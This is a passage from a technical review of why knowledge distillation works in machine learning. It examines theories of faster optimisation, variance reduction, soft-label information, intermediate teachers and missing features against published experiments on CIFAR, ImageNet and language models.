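Xie and colleagues then trained logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The teacher used all the principal components of the images, and the students used 100, 300 or 500 of them. In each case the distilled student approached the optimum in fewer steps. They measured the distance between the student's coefficients and their optimal values, so the test confirms the speed-up but could not have detected better accuracy on new images.

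The language-model experiment used GPT-2 medium as the teacher, GPT-2 small as the student, and web text from the C4 dataset. The variance of the next token can't be observed, so the text was sorted into 13 subsets by the entropy of a model's next-token predictions instead. One student was trained with distillation and one without. Speed was measured at three points in training as the number of steps each student had needed to reach the worse of their two validation losses. The distilled student needed fewer steps on every subset, and the reduction was largest on high-entropy text.

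This fits the theory, though two other factors may contribute. The teacher had trained on 6.1 billion tokens of each subset and the student on 2.48 billion, so the teacher's labels could carry information from text the student was not trained on. Entropy can also be high because the model predicts the text poorly, rather than because the next token is inherently unpredictable.

### Why the two students reach the same solution

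The proof that both students end with the same coefficients is short. Let $h(v^\top b)$ be the student's prediction when its coefficients are $b$. At the optimum, its errors must be uncorrelated with every variable it uses:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(v^\top b)\,v\big] = \mathbb{E}[y\,v].$$

Replacing $y$ with the teacher's prediction $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged because $v$ is part of $x$, so both students must satisfy the same equation. Xie and colleagues assume strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, so the equation has only one solution. On a fixed dataset, the argument works because the teacher has minimised its own loss on the same examples, which makes its errors on them uncorrelated with every input variable.

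Neither part of the argument holds for deep networks. Many settings of their weights fit the training labels equally well, so changing the labels can change which one training finds. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the network trained alone classifies every training example correctly but still lacks half the features. The teacher need not be optimal either. A penalty on its weights leaves its errors correlated with the inputs, and its student then reaches a different solution, as in the regularisation account. The matrix problem is not convex, but all its minima give the same matrix $xx^\top$, so distillation cannot produce a better student there either.

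Xie and colleagues conclude that distillation helps by speeding up optimisation, not by improving generalisation. The assumptions of their models guarantee this conclusion, so the theorems cannot rule out that distillation leads to better solutions in deep networks. They acknowledge that their two settings have "relatively benign geometry" and leave to future work more complex loss surfaces, where training can stop at a poor solution.

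Even in these models, faster learning improves generalisation when data is limited. In the linear case, each step uses a new example, so a student that needs a fifth of the steps also needs a fifth of the data. If both students stop after the same 200 examples, the distilled one will usually predict better on new inputs.

### Imperfect teachers

Real teachers make errors, and a student that trusts them completely will copy them. Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction*, worked out how much an imperfect teacher can help in self-distillation. For linear models, the distilled student's gradient on example $i$ is

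$$g_i(\text{student}) - w\,g_i(\text{teacher}),$$

where each $g_i$ is the gradient that the model would have with the true label. Suppose the best possible prediction for an example is 2, but noise makes its label 3. A student that already predicts 2 has an error of −1, and ordinary training pushes its prediction up. If the teacher predicts 2.1, its error is −0.9. With $w = 1$ the difference is −0.1, and the misleading push is a tenth as strong. The noise cancels because it affects both gradients in the same way.

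With a constant learning rate $\eta$, SGD never settles exactly at the optimum $b^*$. Safaryan and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of $w$ and a small enough learning rate,

$$\mathbb{E}\|b_t - b^*\|^2 \le (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\|b_0 - b^*\|^2 + \frac{2\sigma_*^2}{\mu}\min\big(\eta,\,O(\Delta)\big).$$

Here $b_t$ is the student's weight vector after $t$ steps, $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss, $\sigma_*^2$ is the gradient noise at the optimum, and $\Delta$ is how far the teacher's loss is above the lowest possible loss. The first term shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary SGD. The second term sets a floor on the bound. Ordinary SGD has $\eta$ in place of the minimum in this term, so the teacher lowers the floor if it is good and leaves it unchanged if it is poor.

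The fraction of the noise term that remains at the best teacher weight is

$$1 - \rho^2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta/\eta}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ compares the teacher's gradients on individual examples with those of the optimal model. $\beta$ is the squared length of the teacher's average gradient divided by the average squared length of its gradients. $\beta$ is zero for a teacher at the optimum. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a teacher with $\beta = 0.01$ leaves 33% of the noise term, and one with $\beta = 0.1$ leaves 76%. Small errors matter because the teacher's average gradient pulls the student in the same wrong direction at every step. Adding $w$ times this average back to each update removes the bias, but calculating the average requires one pass through the whole training set.

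Safaryan and colleagues tested the theory with linear classifiers on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 images represented by the features of a pretrained ResNet-50. With a teacher trained by SGD, the lowest training loss came from an intermediate teacher weight, about 0.4 on the CIFAR-10 features. With a teacher very close to the optimum, a weight near 1 was best. These tests measured training loss, so they too concern the speed of learning.

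Variance reduction has the same weakness as the statistical account in explaining self-distillation on clean image labels. If the teacher fits every training label perfectly, its gradient is zero on every example, so the student trains exactly as it would without a teacher. However, the formula is only approximate for deep networks and does not cover higher temperatures.

The opposite extreme is a teacher that supplies the exact Bayes class probabilities. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* shows that if the student can represent these probabilities, its gradient at the optimum is zero on every example, so the noise floor disappears. The benefit goes beyond speed because, on any finite dataset, the correct model minimises the training loss against the Bayes probabilities, whereas hard labels often favour an overfitted model. This does not contradict the fixed-dataset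 theorem of Xie and colleagues, because their teacher learned only from the student's own examples, while the Bayes probabilities contain information that the dataset lacks.

### What the size of a logit reveals

Soft labels can also speed up learning when the hard labels contain no noise. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied a linear teacher that separates two classes with a weight vector $a$. Its soft label for an input $x$ is the sigmoid of $a^\top x$, so the student can recover the exact value of $a^\top x$, whereas a hard label gives only its sign.

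Suppose the teacher's weights are (3, 4). Its logit is 3 for the input (1, 0) and 7 for (1, 1), and these two numbers determine both weights. The hard labels show only that both logits are positive, which is true of infinitely many weight vectors. In general, a student with $d$ weights recovers the teacher exactly from $d$ examples.

With fewer than $d$ examples, many weight vectors match the teacher on all of them. Gradient descent from zero finds the projection of the teacher's weight vector $a$ onto the space that the training inputs span. A student trained only on the input (1, 0), for instance, would learn the weights (3, 0). Each new example can only enlarge that space, so the student's direction never moves further from the teacher's. Phuong and Lampert call this property strong monotonicity and note that training on hard labels lacks it.

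How fast the student learns depends on the geometry of the data. Let $p(\theta)$ be the share of inputs that lie at an angle of at least $\theta$ to the line along $a$. Inputs at nearly 90° are close to the boundary between the classes. For fewer than $d$ examples and any angle $\beta$ between 0° and 90°, the expected rate at which student and teacher disagree on new inputs is at most

$$p(\beta) + p(90^\circ - \beta)^n.$$

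The first term covers new inputs near the boundary. The second is the probability that none of the $n$ training inputs lies close enough to the teacher's direction to guide the student. If a gap between the classes makes $p(\beta) = 0$, and $p(90^\circ - \beta) = 0.8$, 20 examples reduce the bound to about 1.2%. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and 20 examples, students disagreed with their teachers less often when the inputs were better aligned with $a$.

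Generalisation also depends on which of the matching weight vectors gradient descent finds. Phuong and Lampert trained students to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with 100 examples and 784 input variables, then altered the students' weights without changing any training prediction. Larger alterations generally led to more errors on new digits.

Here distillation reaches a better solution, even though the models are linear. The result is compatible with the theorem of Xie and colleagues, which assumes strong convexity. That assumption fails in Phuong and Lampert's setting. Their hard labels always follow the teacher's boundary, so a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, and logistic regression has no finite minimum because larger weights always reduce the loss. Phuong and Lampert's result does not explain how a student could beat its teacher, since with enough data the two are identical.

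### Intermediate teachers

A student can sometimes learn much faster from a partly trained teacher than from a fully trained one. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied students that learn from a series of checkpoints, copies of the teacher saved during its training.

Their main test was sparse parity. Each example has 100 inputs, all either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of six of them. The network is not told which six. Knowing five of the six gives no information about the label without the last one, so gradient descent has very little to guide its search. Accuracy stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Wider networks find the six inputs sooner because they search in more directions at once.

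Panigrahi and colleagues used a teacher with 50,000 hidden units and students with 100. The teacher's accuracy jumped after about 10 million steps. During the jump, its predictions correlated much more strongly with each of the six relevant inputs than with the others. The correlation later faded, because the correct answer does not correlate with any single input. They trained students for a million steps on one intermediate checkpoint and then on the final teacher. They tried checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the jump, and only the middle one brought the student to 100% accuracy. This checkpoint was less accurate than the final teacher, but the student could learn from its errors which inputs mattered.

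They also proved that learning a parity of $k$ out of $d$ inputs from the labels takes at least about $d^{k-1}$ examples, as does distillation from a sufficiently accurate final teacher. With one suitable intermediate checkpoint, the number of examples needed grows only as $d^2$ for a fixed $k$ and a fixed target error. For $k = 6$, doubling the number of inputs multiplies the first requirement by 32 and the second by 4.

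Less noisy targets cannot explain this speed-up. The labels in sparse parity contain no noise, so the Bayes probabilities are the same as the hard labels. Panigrahi and colleagues also set the teacher's temperature to 0.0001, which made its outputs nearly hard labels and removed any effect of softness. Every training step used new examples, so there was no fixed training set to overfit.

They found a similar pattern in BERT language models, which learn to fill in missing words. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the most useful checkpoint came when the teacher relied most on neighbouring words. Students that used intermediate checkpoints became more accurate than those that learned only from the final teacher, and their internal representations reflected the grammar's phrases better. Intermediate checkpoints also raised the accuracy of students trained on Wikipedia and books.

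In these tasks it is hard to tell whether distillation speeds up optimisation or supplies features the student would otherwise lack. A small network trained alone might eventually find the six relevant inputs, but if that takes longer than anyone trains it, the network lacks them in practice. This mechanism does not explain the usual gains from distillation, because the student normally sees only the final teacher, whose outputs did not contain this signal.

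### When copying is cheaper than learning

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies the least data and computation any method needs to turn a trained model into a simpler one. The distiller receives the whole teacher, including its weights, and a sample of unlabelled inputs. It succeeds if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it produces a student that disagrees with the teacher on at most a share $\epsilon$ of new inputs. Distillation is never harder than learning from labelled examples, since the distiller can always use the teacher to label the inputs. Self-distillation is trivial because the distiller can return the teacher unchanged. The theory therefore covers the resources needed to copy a teacher and cannot explain why a student would outperform it.

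Distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed to learn a function of $d$ binary inputs that depends on only $k$ of them, as in sparse parity. Researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy data takes at least about $d^k$ operations. Once a network has learned it, the distiller can choose inputs and observe how the output changes. Finding the relevant inputs and the rule that connects them then takes on the order of $k\log d + 2^k\log(1/\delta)$ evaluations of the network and no data. With $d = 100$ and $k = 6$, $d^k$ is a trillion, while $k \log_2 d$ is about 40 and $2^k$ is 64.

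Access to the teacher's internal activations can help further. Boix-Adserà gives an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network if weighted sums of the activations encode whether an input has followed each path from the top of the tree. In tests on networks trained to compute random trees with five levels and 100 input variables, the most thorough search examined about 0.02% of the possible paths and recovered trees that agreed with the originals on at least 97% of inputs.

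Distillation can also need little data. If the student's class of models can match every teacher to any accuracy, and the possible inputs are countable, then $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ unlabelled examples are enough to reach error $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For an error of 1% with 95% probability, that is 300 examples, however complex the models are. The theorem does not give a fast algorithm, and the count does not include training the teacher.

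The guarantee no longer holds when the student is too limited to match its teacher, as small networks often are. The distiller then has to find the best approximation, which depends on which inputs are common. Boix-Adserà constructs cases in which coming within one percentage point of the best student takes at least a quarter as many examples as there are possible inputs. In some cases with infinitely many possible inputs, no finite number of examples is enough.

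## Do students learn features they would otherwise miss?

According to the missing-features account, a distilled student learns features that the same network would have missed if trained alone. Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared the accuracy of networks trained in different ways and inferred what the networks learned. The few who have tried to count features have reached conflicting results.

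### Ten networks, their ensemble and their students

Allen-Zhu and Li trained six ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each design they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, continuing until training accuracy was close to 100%. They distilled the ensemble of ten into one new network of the same design and, separately, one network into another. These are the results on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-28-2, a 28-layer network:

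| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network on hard labels (mean of ten) | 76.38% |
| Ensemble of the ten | 81.13% |
| Ten networks trained jointly as one large network | 73.18% |
| One student of the ensemble | 79.03% |
| One self-distilled student | 78.12% |
| Ensemble of ten students of the ensemble | 80.35% |

The ensemble beat the average single network by 4.75 percentage points. The ten networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the gain did not come from compensating for a few bad networks.

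Joint training tests whether the ensemble does better because it is bigger. The jointly trained model has the same total size as the ensemble, but its ten networks are trained together with a single loss on their summed output. In the multi-view theory, it behaves like one wide network, in which the gradient fades for every part once the sum classifies an image confidently. The theory therefore predicts no gain, but it does not predict the observed fall of three points. That fall may have occurred because Allen-Zhu and Li reused the training settings for a single network. For the three widest designs, memory limited them to joining four to six networks, and joint training scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than a single network but still well below the ensemble.

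The students' results fit the theory less closely. If the ensemble's whole gain of 4.75 points comes from features that single networks miss, the two-feature model predicts that a student of the ensemble gains all of it and a self-distilled student gains half, about 2.4 points. They actually gained 2.65 and 1.74 points. Across the six designs on CIFAR-100, students of the ensemble recovered between 40% and 84% of its gain, and the widest networks recovered the most.

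The self-distilled students, which had one teacher, gained between 66% and 93% as much as the students of the ten-teacher ensemble, while the model predicts 50%. Perhaps a student can learn only so many new features, so nine extra teachers add little. Or part of the gain may come from something that does not depend on the number of teachers, such as the softness of the labels.

Allen-Zhu and Li put most weight on the last row of the table. If each student has already learned nearly everything in the ensemble, combining ten students should add little. The ten students of the ensemble averaged 78.94%, and combining them added 1.4 points, compared with 4.75 for networks trained on hard labels, so the students had become more alike. Allen-Zhu and Li also say that an ensemble of students does not exceed the original ensemble. It did for three of the six designs, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points,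 which is probably noise.

Allen-Zhu and Li could have favoured distillation by tuning the temperature and teacher weight for the best distilled accuracy and, in self-distillation, by using the teacher's best checkpoint. The tuning seems to have mattered little, because ten further runs with the chosen settings averaged 78.94%, close to the 79.03% in the table.

Other accounts also predict most of these results. Networks with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions helps whatever the cause of those mistakes. On the statistical account, an ensemble estimates the class probabilities more steadily than one network does, so it should be a better teacher. Joint training produces only one estimate, so there is nothing to average. Students that copy the same targets should also resemble one another, whether or not they learn new features. The accuracies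 fit the missing-features account but do not distinguish it from the others.

### Kernel models, Gaussian data and missing channels

Kernel models provide a better test because their features are fixed, so they cannot learn new ones from a teacher. Allen-Zhu and Li's kernel version of a ten-layer ResNet reached 31.90% accuracy on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of ten reached 38.32% and joint training reached 41.47%, so a larger set of features explained the ensemble's advantage here. Distilling the ensemble into one kernel model gave 31.38%, and self-distillation gave 27.64%, both below the single model's accuracy.

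If distillation helped only by supplying less noisy targets, the kernel student should have benefited from the ensemble's labels too. That it did not suggests that the gain in neural networks depends on features changing during training. This does not show that the student would otherwise have missed those features, since extra regularisation could also change what a network learns.

Allen-Zhu and Li use a stricter baseline for kernel models (the best of ten single runs) than for neural networks (the mean). Self-distillation still improved three of the nine kernel models on CIFAR-10, by 0.9 to 2.3 points, but none of the four they tested on CIFAR-100.

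Their second test removed the structure from the data. They generated random inputs from Gaussian distributions or mixtures of them, and labelled them with small fixed-weight networks. Ensembles barely improved on single networks. With labels from a three-layer fully connected network, for example, the best single network reached 68.9% accuracy and the ensemble 69.0%. Results were similar when they randomly changed 10% of the labels, which counts against the idea that ensembles work mainly by averaging out label noise.

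The baseline here was again the best of ten runs, which lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean if results are normally distributed. Accuracies on these data had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1 point, so an ensemble that only tied with the best network may have beaten the average one by roughly a point. That is still much less than the gain on CIFAR-100. The test shows that ensembles need some structure in the data, but Gaussian inputs differ from photographs in many ways, so it does not show that this structure is several sufficient features per class. The test also involved no distillation.

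In the third test, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for redundancy in real images. They trained new networks on the 32-channel output of the first of three blocks in a trained ResNet-28-2. With all 32 channels, single networks averaged 76.09% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and an ensemble of eight reached 80.33%. They also split the channels into eight groups of four and trained one network on each group. The average accuracy of single networks fell to 70.84%, but the ensemble still reached 78.75%.

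So an eighth of the channels is enough to classify most images, as the multi-view assumption requires. The ensemble's accuracy is weaker evidence, because its eight members together still received all 32 channels. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead averaged every eight channels into one, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 76.31%. In a version that started from a later layer, averaging lowered it from 79.63% to 72.90%. The trained network may also have created some of the redundancy by spreading one pattern over many channels.

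Heatmaps from ten ResNet-34 networks given photographs of cars are more direct evidence that networks with different seeds rely on different parts of an object. The experiments in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* also support the idea that each class has several independent features. This evidence concerns the data and the teachers, and does not show whether students learn the extra features.

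### What repeated self-distillation should do

The counting behind Allen-Zhu and Li's self-distillation theorem extends to a chain of students, if each one starts from new random weights and keeps everything its teacher has learned. After $r$ rounds of distillation, the last student has the features of $r+1$ independent networks, so its error is

$$\mu\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{r+1}.$$

The error is $\mu/2$ for the first teacher, then $\mu/4$, $\mu/8$ and $\mu/16$. This sequence is an extrapolation, since Allen-Zhu and Li proved a result for one round only.

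The prediction changes if the two features of a class are not equally easy to learn. Let each network learn the easier one with probability $p$. The error after $r$ rounds becomes $\frac{\mu}{2}\big(p^{r+1} + (1-p)^{r+1}\big)$:

| Rounds of distillation | Error if $p = 0.5$ | Error if $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first teacher) | 0.50μ | 0.50μ |
| 1 | 0.25μ | 0.41μ |
| 2 | 0.13μ | 0.37μ |
| 3 | 0.06μ | 0.33μ |

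Unequal features make the gains smaller and spread them more evenly over the rounds. In neither case does accuracy fall.

Pham and colleagues ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two designs, ResNet-18 and VGG16, with and without strong data augmentation. They tried teacher weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and ran each setting three times. Averaging their results over the three weights gives:

| Design | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
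|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.57% | 95.79% | 95.58% | 95.61% |
| ResNet-18, augmented | 97.15% | 97.31% | 97.38% | 97.42% |
| VGG16 | 94.39% | 94.44% | 94.29% | 94.24% |
| VGG16, augmented | 96.19% | 96.40% | 96.37% | 96.35% |

The first round of self-distillation helped even the strongest teacher. Eleven of the twelve combinations of design, augmentation and teacher weight improved in that round, and the twelfth was 0.01 points worse. Only three improved again in the second round. Pham and colleagues conclude that the multi-view hypothesis may not be enough to explain self-distillation.

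The augmented ResNet-18 is an exception, with successive gains of 0.16, 0.07 and 0.04 points, each about half the one before, as the equal-features model predicts. The other three rows show losses of between 0.03 and 0.22 points in round two. Mobahi and colleagues' regularisation theory predicts a rise followed by a fall, but not the round in which the fall should begin.

### How much the repeated rounds prove

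Defenders of the missing-features account can point out that the expected second-round improvement is too small for three runs to detect reliably. A first gain of 0.16 points implies a second of about 0.08, but the standard deviation between runs of the same setting was as high as 0.17. This defence works better for the augmented networks than for the plain ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell by about 0.2 points in the second round at all three teacher weights.

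Pham and colleagues also saved the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy in each round and used it as the next teacher. This makes the reported accuracies somewhat too high and leaves no untouched test set for judging differences of a tenth of a point. But the bias should be similar in every round, so it is unlikely to have hidden steady improvement across rounds.

A further defence is that real images have many features per class, some much more common than others. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* supports this with measurements from twenty ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 45,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. It defined a network's features as the 50 main directions of variation (principal components) in its last hidden layer, then grouped features from different networks if their values rose and fell together across the test images. Of the 680 resulting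 groups, a few appeared in many images and most in only a few. Features that appeared in more images had also been learned by more networks. A student would therefore probably learn the common features without a teacher, so the teacher would mainly pass on rare ones.

That would explain why later gains are small, but the table for $p = 0.9$ shows that it would not explain why accuracy falls. For accuracy to fall, the student has to lose something. The ordinary distillation loss allows this because, unlike the loss in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, it can lower the student's scores. Pham and colleagues found that the logits of student and teacher became more similar with every round, so later students were copying more closely and contributing less of their own.

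The same study also contradicts the original multi-view model on one point. In that model, images with more features of their class are easier to classify, but the twenty networks were most confident about images with few measured features. However, some of the measured features may not be evidence for the correct class, so they may differ from the features in the model.

Pham and colleagues also raise a weaker objection. They distilled ensembles of two to nine networks into single students, which improved as the ensembles grew but always remained less accurate than their teachers. Pham and colleagues say this gap contradicts the multi-view hypothesis. But Allen-Zhu and Li's own students also trailed their ensembles, as did He and Ozay's. The theorem guarantees near-equal accuracy only for its idealised data, and a real student can learn some of an ensemble's features without learning them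 all.

Their test of "born-again" ensembles is more informative. Furlanello and colleagues had built these ensembles by averaging the outputs of successive generations of students. The counting argument above implies that the last of three generations has the features of three independent networks, so an ensemble of the three generations should be about as accurate as an ensemble of three networks trained separately. Pham and colleagues found that the separately trained ensemble was better at all three teacher weights, and that the gap narrowed as students relied less on their teachers. Features evidently did not accumulate from one generation to the next as the simple model requires.

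### Flat minima as an alternative

Pham and colleagues prefer to explain self-distillation by the shape of the loss around the trained weights. In a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and many researchers associate flatness with good generalisation. Pham's team measured flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction, and its trace is the sum of curvatures in all directions. Lower values mean a flatter minimum.

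On CIFAR-10, the first student had a lower trace and a lower largest eigenvalue than its teacher. In later rounds, both measures fluctuated around the first student's values. Accuracy followed roughly the same pattern, improving once and then making no steady progress.

Other results in the same paper fit less well. Pham and colleagues also trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that searches for flat minima. They report that the self-distilled students reached flatter minima than the SAM networks. Yet without augmentation, ResNet-18 reached 96.25% accuracy with SAM, compared with an average of 95.79% for the first-round students, and SAM was also ahead in the other three rows of the table. (The paper's text mistakenly gives 96.25% as a third-round self-distillation result.) Augmentation also made teachers more accurate and their minima sharper.

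An appendix adds results for ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers:

| Model | Accuracy | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23% | 197.5 | 9.2 |
| Round 1 | 95.94% | 205.8 | 11.2 |
| Round 2 | 95.67% | 98.6 | 8.3 |
| Round 3 | 95.17% | 271.7 | 12.9 |

The first student was the most accurate of the four models, but its minimum was sharper than the teacher's on both measures. The second student had by far the flattest minimum and was less accurate than the first. Only the third student, with the sharpest minimum and the lowest accuracy, follows the expected pattern. The table gives no spread between runs, so these differences may reflect chance, but flatness did not accompany the gain in every case Pham and colleagues measured.

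A student could reach a flatter minimum and also learn features it would otherwise miss. One that recognises a car by several parts might tolerate small changes to its weights better than one that relies only on the wheels. Pham and colleagues themselves cite earlier work showing that a flat minimum does not guarantee good generalisation.

### Counting what networks use

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, tried to count features directly. They divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and worked out how much random noise each cell could take before the output of a chosen layer changed noticeably. If a cell tolerates a lot of noise, the layer makes little use of it. They counted a cell as a "visual concept" if it tolerated much less noise than the average background cell, and they counted concepts on the object separately from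 those in the background.

Researchers compared a student with a baseline of the same design trained on the ordinary labels. For VGG-16 on photographs of birds, the first fully connected layer had 34.0 concepts on the bird in the teacher, 29.6 in the student and 22.5 in the baseline. In a larger comparison on the same photographs, with stronger teachers, AlexNet and three VGG designs had more bird concepts in the students than in the baselines in all twelve layers tested, but ResNet-152 had slightly fewer in all three layers tested.

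Cheng and colleagues trained these students to reproduce the numbers in one of the teacher's intermediate layers instead of its soft labels, and those numbers are a much richer signal than class probabilities. In the larger comparison, the teachers had also trained on ImageNet, a far bigger collection of photographs, so the students could learn patterns from them that no network could have learned from the birds alone. Counting cells also only approximates counting features, because two networks can use the same region of an image for different reasons.

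In an extended version of the work, *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) narrow their explanation to distillation from intermediate layers. They think that a teacher's final output contains very little information about its detailed features, and that training on it mainly emphasises easy examples. Allen-Zhu and Li hold nearly the opposite view, that the small probabilities in the output lead the student to a missing feature.

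Kang and Kim (2026) studied ordinary distillation in *What Do Students Learn?*. On CIFAR-100, they trained twenty ResNet-18 networks alone, twenty ResNet-18 students with ResNet-152 teachers, and twenty of the teachers. They measured features with the method of principal components and groups described above. The students shared 170 groups of features with the teachers, compared with 96 for the networks trained alone. For an average image, 71 groups were active in the networks trained alone, 60 in the students and 59 in the teachers. The groups that the students lacked appeared mostly in few images. Kang and Kim conclude that distillation acts as a regulariser that prunes rare features and leaves the student with a compact, reusable set.

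This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that students learn more. The method takes exactly 50 components from every network, so one network can never have more than 50 active features, and the averages of 60 and 71 must combine all twenty networks of a kind. The students' lower average can therefore mean that the twenty students resemble one another more closely, without any single student using fewer features. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on ensembles of students also suggest this resemblance.

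The two accounts are also less opposed here than they seem. In the multi-view theory, a network trained alone fits its last few training images by memorising their noise. A measurement might well record these memorised patterns as rare features. If a student replaced several of them with one real feature from its teacher, its feature count would fall even though it had learned a feature it would otherwise have missed. The larger overlap with the teachers' features fits this reading, but it would also appear if the student only reweighted features it already had. For self-distillation, even the overlap is uncertain, since Lanzillotta and colleagues found that students' features did not consistently align with their teachers'.

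In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) count something closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's idea of a feature that is sufficient by itself. A "minimal sufficient view" is a part of an image for which the network makes the same prediction when the rest is replaced with average pixel values, but removing any more would change the prediction. Their algorithm removes the least important regions one by one until it reaches such a view, then hides that view and searches the rest of the image for another. In one photograph of a cat, it found six separate views for a ResNet-101 network, including an ear and the stripes on the body.

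Predictions with more views were more often correct. On ImageNet, ResNet-101 was right 53.8% of the time when its prediction had one view, 80.8% with two and 93.7% with ten or more. Across a range of standard networks, the average number of views had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The correlation suggests that using several sufficient features is associated with good generalisation. It may also arise because clear, typical images are easier to classify when masked, or because better networks are less affected by large grey patches. The results also show that ordinary networks use several views without distillation, so the theory is too simple for real images if it assumes that each network learns one feature per class. Kawano and colleagues did not test distilled students, and they state that their views have no direct relation to Allen-Zhu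 and Li's, although images of the same class often produced similar views. Their method could easily be used to compare the number of views before and after self-distillation, which would provide direct evidence on whether students learn features they would otherwise miss.

### What a decisive test would measure

A test of this explanation has to identify specific features that the teacher has learned and that the same student would miss if trained alone, and then show that those features cause the gain in accuracy. Counting features is not enough, because a student could have more of them and be more accurate for another reason.

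Tools for the first step already exist for language models. *Sparse crosscoders*, which *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, express the internal activations of two networks in terms of one shared list of features. For an input $x$, let $a^{(A)}(x)$ and $a^{(B)}(x)$ be the activations of networks A and B. The crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(A)}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{(A)}(x) + W^{(B)}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{(B)}(x) + b\Big)$$

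and reconstructs each network's activations from $f(x)$ with a separate decoder. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the size of each feature's decoder weights. A feature that only network A has is of no use for reconstructing B, so its weights in B's decoder shrink towards zero. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a crosscoder to a student language model at different stages of training, to follow how distillation changes its use of features.

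Researchers could test the missing-features account by training two image classifiers from the same starting weights and with the same order of examples. One would learn from hard labels and the other from the labels of a teacher with different starting weights. Researchers would then look for features that the teacher and the distilled student share but the hard-label network lacks. If the account is right, the student's extra correct answers should be concentrated on images where one of these features is the only strong evidence for the class, and deleting these features from the student should remove most of its advantage.

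Training a third network would distinguish this account from the regularisation account. It would have the same starting weights and order of examples as the other two, but its teacher would be the hard-label network, so the teacher would have no features that the hard-label network lacks. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, this student should gain little or nothing, because the starting weights determine which features a network learns. If it improved as much as a student with an independent teacher, learning missing features could not be the main reason that self-distillation works.

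## Does the content of soft labels matter, or only their softness?

A teacher's soft label puts less than full probability on the correct class, by an amount that varies from example to example, and divides the rest unequally among the wrong classes. Label smoothing lowers the probability of the correct class by the same amount for every example and divides the rest equally. With $K$ classes and a smoothing amount $\varepsilon$, the hard label $y$ becomes

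$$y^{LS}_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and three classes, the label for the photograph of a dog changes from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.93, 0.03, 0.03). Cat and car have the same probability, so the label contains no information about which is more similar to a dog. If training on such labels works as well as distillation, the information in the teacher's predictions is unnecessary.

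### Distillation as learned label smoothing

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, showed that the two methods have nearly the same loss. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of $1/K$. Up to constants, the losses at temperature 1 are

$$L_{LS} = (1-\varepsilon)\,H(y,q) + \varepsilon\,H(u,q), \qquad L_{KD} = (1-w)\,H(y,q) + w\,H(p,q).$$

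Label smoothing is therefore distillation from a teacher that outputs a uniform distribution for every input, rather than a learned one.

Raising the temperature makes the teacher's labels more uniform, but it does not remove their content if the loss softens the student's output by the same temperature. Yuan and colleagues' loss does this, so their further argument that higher temperatures should make distillation more like label smoothing does not follow. At temperature 100, the dog teacher's logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, but the student can match them exactly only if its own logits have the same gaps. Hinton and colleagues showed that distillation at very high temperatures amounts to matching logits.

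The experiments are stronger evidence. If distillation works by passing on knowledge, a bad teacher should not help. Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for a single epoch (one pass through the data), to 15.48% accuracy, and used it to teach MobileNetV2, a small network that reached 68.38% without a teacher. The student reached 70.65%, a gain of 2.27 points, compared with a gain of 2.67 points from a fully trained ResNet-18. They also reversed the usual roles and used MobileNetV2 to teach a ResNet-18, which was already more than seven points better. The ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 75.87% to 77.28%.

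However, the soft labels from both kinds of teacher still have some content. With 100 classes, 15% accuracy is fifteen times better than guessing, and a network that confuses a beaver with an otter has still learned something about both. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, a one-epoch teacher with 9.41% accuracy improved the small network ShuffleNetV2 by only 0.15 points, compared with 0.68 for the fully trained teacher. The missing-features account can also explain the reversed experiment, since a weak network may have learned features that a stronger one lacks.

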